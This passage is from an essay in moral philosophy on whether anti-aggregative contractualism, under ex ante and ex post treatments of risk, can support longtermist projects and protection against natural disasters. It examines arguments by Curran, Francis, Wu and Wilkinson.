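They have more reason to worry about the choice from a single citizen's point of view. The research halves her risk of death whether or not her neighbours would die with her, so it is unclear why the link between her risk and theirs should decide whether Arthur may leave the patients to die. Francis develops this worry into an objection to the ex post view as a whole.

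Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the drawn ticket will die. We can either stop the lottery or spare 99 million other people a broken finger. There is a 99 per cent chance that someone will die, so on the ex post view we must stop the lottery, just as we would have to if one man held all 99 million tickets.

Now suppose that Bill is the only entrant and holds one ticket. We may surely spare the fingers, since we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though driving puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death. But Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries. Francis concludes that the ex post view makes the strength of one person's claim depend on how many others have similar claims. That conflicts with the separateness of persons, which was supposed to explain why we should not aggregate.

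Michael Otsuka defends the ex post view by arguing that the strong claim belongs to whoever will die, and that this person is real even if we cannot identify him. Francis replies that if Bill is that person, he should have an equally strong claim when he is the only entrant. But a claim that is strong only if Bill will die cannot guide our decision, because we have to decide before we know whether he will.

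Francis then argues for the opposite of Curran's conclusion. We should save the 800 New Yorkers rather than Ted, so a one-in-10,000 risk of death must be relevant to certain death. If the relevance of a person's claim cannot depend on how her risk is connected with other people's, that risk must still be relevant when the eight million New Yorkers would either all die or all survive. We should therefore protect them rather than the 100 Texans, which saves 800 lives in expectation instead of 100. The same reasoning would lead Arthur to fund the research.

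Curran could resist by denying that we must assess claims in this individual way. But that would make it harder for her to keep using the separateness of persons as an argument against adding up the citizens' claims, and she might have to rely more on respect.

### Should we discount before or after judging relevance?

Curran credits Kacper Kowalczyk with another way to defend the research. She discounts each claim before asking whether it is relevant, but we could reverse the order. Before discounting, every citizen has a claim against death, which is plainly relevant to a patient's claim against death. If we then add up the 100 million claims and discount them, they outweigh the patients' claims by 50 to ten.

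Curran replies with the case of a new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would make many flights much shorter but create a tiny risk that a falling plane kills the islander. The route seems justifiable. But if we judge relevance before discounting, we compare the passengers' convenience with the islander's death, and the passengers' claims are irrelevant. We could then never impose even a tiny risk of serious harm for the sake of smaller benefits. Curran thinks this would make the ex post view unworkably cautious.

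This is a good reply to the proposal as she states it, but there are other ways to judge relevance before discounting. Francis describes one that compares claims separately within each possible course of events. If the plane would crash, the islander's claim excludes the passengers' claims. If it would not crash, which is almost certain, nothing competes with the passengers' claims. We may therefore open the route. Arthur may also fund the research. There is a one in two million chance that it would prevent the catastrophe. In that case, 100 million claims against death compete with ten, and after discounting they still outweigh the ten by 50 to ten.

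Francis rejects this method, for good reason. Suppose Ted has a 99 per cent chance of dying, and we can either save him or prevent an enormous number of people from breaking a finger. In the one per cent of cases where Ted would survive anyway, nothing serious weighs against saving the fingers. With enough fingers, even one per cent of their total outweighs Ted's claim, so under this method we would have to leave him to an almost certain death.

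### A third way of limiting aggregation

The abstract for a talk at Oxford's Philosophy Faculty, *DPhil Seminar (Friday – Week 7, TT23)* (2023), outlines a more ambitious defence of longtermism. The unnamed speaker agrees that the standard ex ante and ex post views fit badly with longtermism, but finds both views highly implausible. The speaker argues that we should either reject them or amend them in ways that happen to make them compatible with longtermism, then defends a largely overlooked alternative and concludes that rejecting full aggregation does not make longtermism significantly less plausible. The abstract does not describe the alternative, so its merits are hard to judge.

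One reader of Fischer's post took a similar position and mentioned unpublished work by Francis with similar results. The reader suggested that a small chance of a much better life gives someone a more significant claim than a mild headache or the pleasure of watching part of a football match does. That is plausible for a one per cent chance but less so for Arthur's citizens, since people accept a small risk of death when they drive to the pharmacy for aspirin.

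Francis's 2024 working paper sets out an alternative in detail. It notes that the strength of a claim helps to decide whether the claim stays relevant when it competes with a stronger one, whether it makes weaker claims irrelevant, and how much it adds to the total. Philosophers have usually assumed that the same measure of strength applies to all three. Francis proposes that whether a claim stays relevant should depend on the worst harm the person might suffer, with no discount for improbability, while the other two should depend on the person's expected loss.

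On this view, the citizens' claims remain relevant because each citizen might die, so Arthur may add them up and should fund the research. The view also seems to give the right answer about the flight path. If the islander's risk is one in ten million, his claim has a strength of only 0.00001 when we ask whether it excludes others. A passenger's claim against arriving late has a strength of 0.01, so it stays relevant and we may open the route. In Late Train, the man on the track faces certain death, so his claim still excludes the delays. Curran's reply to Kowalczyk therefore does not rule out this alternative.

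The view faces an objection of its own. Suppose that one Californian, chosen at random, will die and everyone in Texas will have a migraine, and we can prevent only one of these outcomes. No Californian runs a large enough risk to make the migraines irrelevant, so the view implies that if there are enough Texans, we should prevent the migraines and let someone die. Joe Horton thinks it bizarre to put a known person's life before any number of trivial harms but not to do the same for an unknown person's.

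Francis answers with the example of in-flight entertainment. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that we should stop. It would seem much clearer that we should stop if making them killed several known people with a rare allergy. The example shows that many of us do react differently to known and unknown victims. Someone who thinks we should save the 800 New Yorkers rather than Ted may wonder why this difference should matter for in-flight entertainment but not in that case.

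Another difficulty is that the risks we count can depend on how we identify people. Suppose we know that a virus will kill Superman, who is equally likely to be Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. We could count one certain death or two 50 per cent risks, and the choice may determine whether other people's lesser injuries are relevant. Francis proposes that we give each person the risk that she would assign to herself. This solves the problem only when everyone has the same information, as Arthur and the citizens presumably do.

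Letting the worst possible harm decide whether a claim stays relevant also creates a problem. Almost any delay carries some tiny chance of killing a passenger, perhaps because she reaches hospital too late. If that chance makes her whole claim relevant, her inconvenience counts against the man on the track, and the claims of enough passengers would outweigh his life. A natural amendment would be to count only her risk of death and not her inconvenience, but enough tiny risks could still outweigh a certain death.

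Even if the view succeeds, it helps only partial aggregationists. Francis assumes partial aggregation. Someone who rejects all aggregation can accept that the citizens' claims are relevant, but she cannot add them up, so she must still fund the procedure.

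## Does the argument also rule out protection against natural disasters?

Someone who rejects Arthur's research because each citizen's claim is so weak may have to reject many ordinary safety measures too. Curran raises this worry in her chapter with a case called Natural Disaster. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing everyone there. An expensive engineering project would prevent any deaths from an eruption. In a faraway city, a patient called Donald will die unless we pay for his treatment, and we cannot afford both the project and the treatment.

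The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation (10<sup>7</sup> × 0.0005). But the citizens share a single risk, so each citizen's claim has only 0.05 per cent of its full strength, ex post as well as ex ante. Donald's claim is about 2,000 times as strong, so a contractualist must treat Donald.

Curran calls ruling out protection against natural disasters "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite". Governments seem obliged to guard against such disasters, even if some of the money could have gone to gravely ill people, and any minimally plausible theory for setting priorities must arguably at least allow it. The ex ante view has a wider problem, because many public health policies also reduce each person's risk only slightly.

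Partial aggregationists may be able to defend protection against natural disasters more easily than Curran suggests. A citizen's risk in Natural Disaster is one in 2,000, which is a thousand times the reduction that Arthur's research offers. A duty to accept a one-in-2,000 risk of death to save a stranger is much less obvious than a duty to accept a one-in-two-million risk. If you may refuse the larger risk, the citizens' claims pass the Sacrifice Test. If those claims are also relevant, they outweigh Donald's by 5,000 to one. But this defence only works for fairly large risks. If the volcano had a one-in-two-million chance of erupting, the project would still save five lives in expectation, but the partial aggregationist would face the same problem as in Arthur's case.

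### Judging whole programmes

Curran's first defence is that we can justify a programme of disaster measures even if we cannot justify each measure alone. In her case Lottery, we can either save one life or receive one ticket in a lottery with *N* tickets. If our ticket wins, we save 100,000 people. As long as *N* is below 100,000, the ticket saves more lives in expectation. But unless *N* is very small, we cannot reasonably expect to win, so an opponent of aggregation who takes the ex post view would save the one person.

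In Grand Lottery, we can either save *X* lives or receive one ticket in each of *X* such lotteries. The chance of winning at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*X*</sup>, which is about 63 per cent when *X* equals *N* and 95 per cent when *X* equals 3*N*. If each ticket has a 0.05 per cent chance, like the volcano project, we need about 6,000 tickets to reach 95 per cent. We would then give up 6,000 lives for a 95 per cent chance of saving at least 100,000. The claims on the two sides are nearly equal in strength, so even a full non-aggregationist could favour the larger group.

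The defence works better for common disasters than for volcanic eruptions, since few governments have 6,000 separate volcanoes to deal with. If each of 60 towns has a 5 per cent chance of a deadly flood, and the floods are independent, a programme that protects all 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of saving lives.

Curran doubts that the defence applies to far-future catastrophes, because we would need too many projects. If each had a 0.0000005 chance of success, as in Arthur's case, we would need about six million independent projects for a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If ten patients died for each project, the programme would result in 60 million deaths. Real projects are also unlikely to be fully independent because, as Curran notes, many rest on similar assumptions and models.

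However, it matters whether the projects address different risks or the same one. Curran says that her defence also covers programmes aimed at a single risk, which amount to buying several tickets in one lottery. Arthur's donation halves a one-in-a-million risk, so repeating it can never give us more than a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. But suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and that 100,000 projects as effective as Arthur's would together reduce it to 5 per cent. If we judge these projects as a programme, each citizen has a claim with 5 per cent of its full strength. A partial aggregationist could well regard that as relevant, since few people think we must accept a 5 per cent risk of death to save a stranger. So if a catastrophe is likely enough and a large programme could reduce the risk enough, Curran's defence of disaster protection also supports that programme.

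The defence also gives an ex ante contractualist no help if each lottery protects a different group, because buying more tickets doesn't raise any one group's chance of rescue. A resident of the first flood-prone town has the same 5 per cent risk whether the programme covers one town or 60, so her ex ante claim is unchanged. On the ex post view, someone will very probably owe her life to the programme, and that person has a strong claim. But Francis would ask who holds this claim, as he did about the lottery in which 99 million people each had one ticket, since nobody in any of the towns runs a 95 per cent risk.

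Curran admits two further problems. The first concerns programmes that will probably save lives but have a substantial chance of failing. If a programme has a 70 per cent chance of success, it seems wrong to dismiss it out of hand. Yet each person's claim to it has only 70 per cent of the strength of a claim against certain death, and a full non-aggregationist cannot make up the difference by adding claims together. Curran suggests that contractualists could accept this limit, since the defence at least covers the programmes that would be hardest to give up. They could also adopt partial aggregation. Claims at 70 per cent of full strength are surely relevant to Donald's, so enough of them would outweigh his.

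The other problem is that useless measures can "piggyback" on a justified programme. Suppose a programme of flood defences is almost certain to save many lives, and we add a sea wall where the sea will never reach. The enlarged programme is still almost certain to save those lives, so it still seems justified. By Curran's conditions, it is justified even if the useless wall uses up the money for Donald's treatment, because one claim like his does not match the many claims in favour of the programme. Arthur could attach his AI research to the flood defences in the same way.

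One could reply that each measure must contribute something to the programme, but if any contribution is enough, Arthur's research qualifies. If the contribution must be large enough to compete with Donald's claim, a flood defence with a 5 per cent chance of saving anyone may not qualify, and we are again judging measures one at a time. The programme defence works only because the ex post view lets us judge a series of acts differently from each act in it, as with the nurse's injections. Curran acknowledges this, but she does not say how to decide which measures belong together.

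### Measures that work when disaster strikes

Her second defence applies to individual measures. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in earthquakes, and good evacuation plans reduce deaths when a volcano erupts. Such a measure is unlikely to save anyone in a given year only because disasters are rare. Over a longer period, a disaster becomes more likely, so the measure is more likely to save lives. Curran thinks the obstacle for far-future projects is our lack of control, so considering a longer period does not make us more confident that they will succeed.

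How long we have to wait depends on the disaster. In a city with a 2 per cent chance of a deadly earthquake each year, earthquake-resistant buildings have about a 95 per cent chance of saving lives within 150 years. If the volcano's 0.05 per cent is also a yearly chance, the engineering project would have to last about 6,000 years to have the same chance of saving lives. Over one century, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of saving anybody. The defence therefore justifies earthquake-resistant buildings much more easily than the project in Natural Disaster, unless that project lasts for thousands of years.

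Curran finds it peculiar that the ex post contractualist can now favour some long-term projects, such as constructing strong buildings. Many of the people these buildings save will be born long after the builders have died. She accepts this result because such projects reliably protect people from harms that are likely to occur at some point, whereas typical longtermist projects offer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

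But some measures against global catastrophes might work reliably too. Curran lists asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes among the catastrophes that worry longtermists. Like an earthquake-resistant building, a system that could deflect any large asteroid would have a low chance of saving anyone only because large asteroids rarely come. It might still fail Curran's test, because asteroids big enough to threaten humanity are so rare that none may arrive while the system lasts. The volcano project might fail for the same reason.

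Pandemics are more common. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that several longtermists recommend stronger healthcare systems as protection against pandemics, from ordinary ones to those that could end humanity. If stronger systems reliably save lives in ordinary pandemics, they pass Curran's test. But the ordinary pandemics would provide the justification, and the extinction risk would add little. A reliable method for preventing AI disasters would also pass if such a disaster were likely enough. So Curran's distinction separates projects by how reliable they are and how often we will need them, not by whether they address natural disasters or global catastrophes.

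Francis credits Michael Otsuka with a suggestion that may better separate disaster protection from projects for the far future. A government could adopt a general policy of saving the greater expected number of people. Before anyone knows who will fall ill or live beneath a volcano, this policy is in everyone's interest, so the government could justify it to each person without adding up claims. The government could protect the city under this policy even though doing so would probably save nobody on this occasion. The same argument would not obviously support projects for the far future, because people alive now would pay for the policy while most of the benefits went to others. The argument would support Arthur's research if a government made the choice, since the 100 million citizens are already alive. But Donald already knows he is ill, and he might reasonably ask why a policy that was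 once in his interest should settle what we owe him now.

### Which commitment should give way?

Curran offers three readings of her argument. On one, people who are confident that we may not add up small claims can conclude that longtermism is mistaken, at least as a view about our duty to help others. On another, those confident that we should protect ourselves against catastrophes can conclude that anti-aggregative views are mistaken, because these views are not sensitive enough to how much is at stake and would be hard to live by. She says that on this second reading the article is about aggregation, and the far future is just a useful counterexample.

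Her third reading is that both convictions may remain attractive even though no theory can satisfy both. It still seems to Curran that a plausible theory must not require us to let the man die in Late Train, and must at least permit us to attend to catastrophic risks and natural disasters.

Arguments unrelated to the future support the second reading. Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that no partially aggregative view can deal adequately with risk. Dougherty (2013) had already pointed to a similar conflict in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. We may expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure a headache, but we may not cure many headaches instead of saving a life. Yet if we take the tiny risk enough times, somebody will probably die.

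In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) sets out a version of Horton's argument in three cases, using "a zillion" for some enormous number. In the first, you can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, but there is a one-in-a-zillion chance that this will kill somebody else. It seems you should snap. In the second, one snap cures a zillion headaches and kills one random member of another group of a zillion people. A partial aggregationist says you must not snap.

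In the third case, you walk down a corridor with a zillion rooms on each side. Pressing the button between each pair of rooms cures the headache of the person on the left and gives the person on the right one of the zillion tickets in a lottery whose winner will die. Each press seems just like the snap in the first case, so you may press every button. But if you press them all, you cure a zillion headaches and one person will certainly die, which the partial aggregationist forbade in the second case.

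Curran's own examples are open to this argument. She permits the flight path over the island but forbids us to let the man die in Late Train. Yet if we open enough flight paths over enough islands, a plane will almost certainly kill someone. An ex ante theorist can avoid this problem by permitting the snap in the second case, because each person runs only a tiny risk, but then she faces the objection about statistical lives again.

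Wu replies that the problem does not come from risk. Suppose a partial aggregationist would save 20 arms rather than one life and 20 fingers rather than one arm, but would save one life rather than any number of fingers. She faces these choices on three successive days:

| Day | She saves | She could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

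Each choice follows her principles. Yet over the three days she saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, when the opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each. Wu concludes that partial aggregationists must deny that a series of individually correct choices is always correct as a whole.

He thinks they can reasonably deny it, because other common moral beliefs have the same consequence. If you are already suffering great pain, you should probably endure one more second of it to spare a hundred people an hour each. But you need not endure decades of great pain to spare any number of people an hour each, even though decades are made up of seconds. This is a fair reply to the charge that partial aggregation is uniquely inconsistent. It also fits well with Curran's defence of disaster programmes, which also requires that a whole can have a different moral status from its parts. However,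 the partial aggregationist in the corridor still has no clear guidance about which buttons to press.

### Can we deny that the long-term option is better?

Wilkinson's paper tests a different way of resisting longtermism. Many critics reject it on moral grounds, without examining how many future people there will be or what we can do for them. They must deny what Wilkinson calls In-Principle Longtermism. This is the thesis that a prospect with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of improving the far future can be better than a certain benefit to everyone now alive, even if improving the future changes who will live in it. He shows that four principles together imply this thesis:

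- **Prospect Separability:** adding the same independent prospect to two options does not change which is better. What happened in ancient Egypt, for example, should not affect how we rank policies today.
- **Anonymity:** an outcome is equally good if different people occupy the same levels of well-being.
- **Solipsist's Pareto:** if two outcomes contain only the same one person, the better outcome is the one in which she is better off.
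- **Stochastic Dominance:** an option is better if it is at least as likely as another to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level.

The first three principles imply that we should rank outcomes by adding up some measure of each person's well-being. Stochastic Dominance extends this ranking to risky options. In Wilkinson's proof, future people outnumber present people by at least 1,001 to one. We can either give everyone now alive a great life instead of an okay one, or take a one-in-1,000 chance of doing the same for everyone in the future. The second option produces slightly more great lives in expectation, but Wilkinson does not assume that we should maximise expected value. He adds the same independent and extremely uncertain background prospect to both options. With that background, the gamble on the future is more likely than the sure benefit to reach any given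 level of value, so it is better by Stochastic Dominance. Prospect Separability then implies that it is also better without the background.

Given this result, anyone who thinks that small chances for many people cannot add up to something better than a sure benefit for a few has to give up at least one of the four principles. But the result does not imply that delaying enough passengers is worse than one death. Wilkinson allows sums that do not behave like ordinary numbers, so one kind of harm could be worse than any quantity of another. His proof compares equal benefits to present and future people, which makes it closer to Arthur's choice than to Late Train.

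Wilkinson also says explicitly that he is concerned with what is better, not with what we ought to do. Curran can therefore accept his conclusion, since the scepticism she works with is deontic. But his result does make her position harder to accept in one way, because if we cannot plausibly deny that the long-term option is better, a sceptic who treats the ten patients has to admit that she may be choosing something much worse.

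Heikkinen advises longtermists to take the second of Curran's readings and argue against anti-aggregative views. They could instead limit longtermism to cases in which future people have claims similar in strength to the strongest present claims. He considers whether this might lead them to concentrate on preventing extreme suffering, but thinks it would rule out all but very few of their actual projects, because almost all of them resemble either Lisa's foundation or Sarah's donation to AI research. Work on extinction risk may resemble both, and Heikkinen regards it as too central to longtermism to give up. Following his advice would narrow longtermism's appeal, though Greaves and MacAskill wanted it to appeal to people with many different moral views. He also thinks deontic opposition to aggregation is not obviously wrong, so longtermists would need a substantive argument against it.

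On Francis's alternative view, the claims of the citizens below the volcano stay relevant because any of them might die. We may therefore add up their claims and protect the city, while the man in Late Train still comes first. If the objections to this view can be met, Curran's third reading is too pessimistic, and a partial aggregationist can keep both convictions, though a full non-aggregationist cannot.
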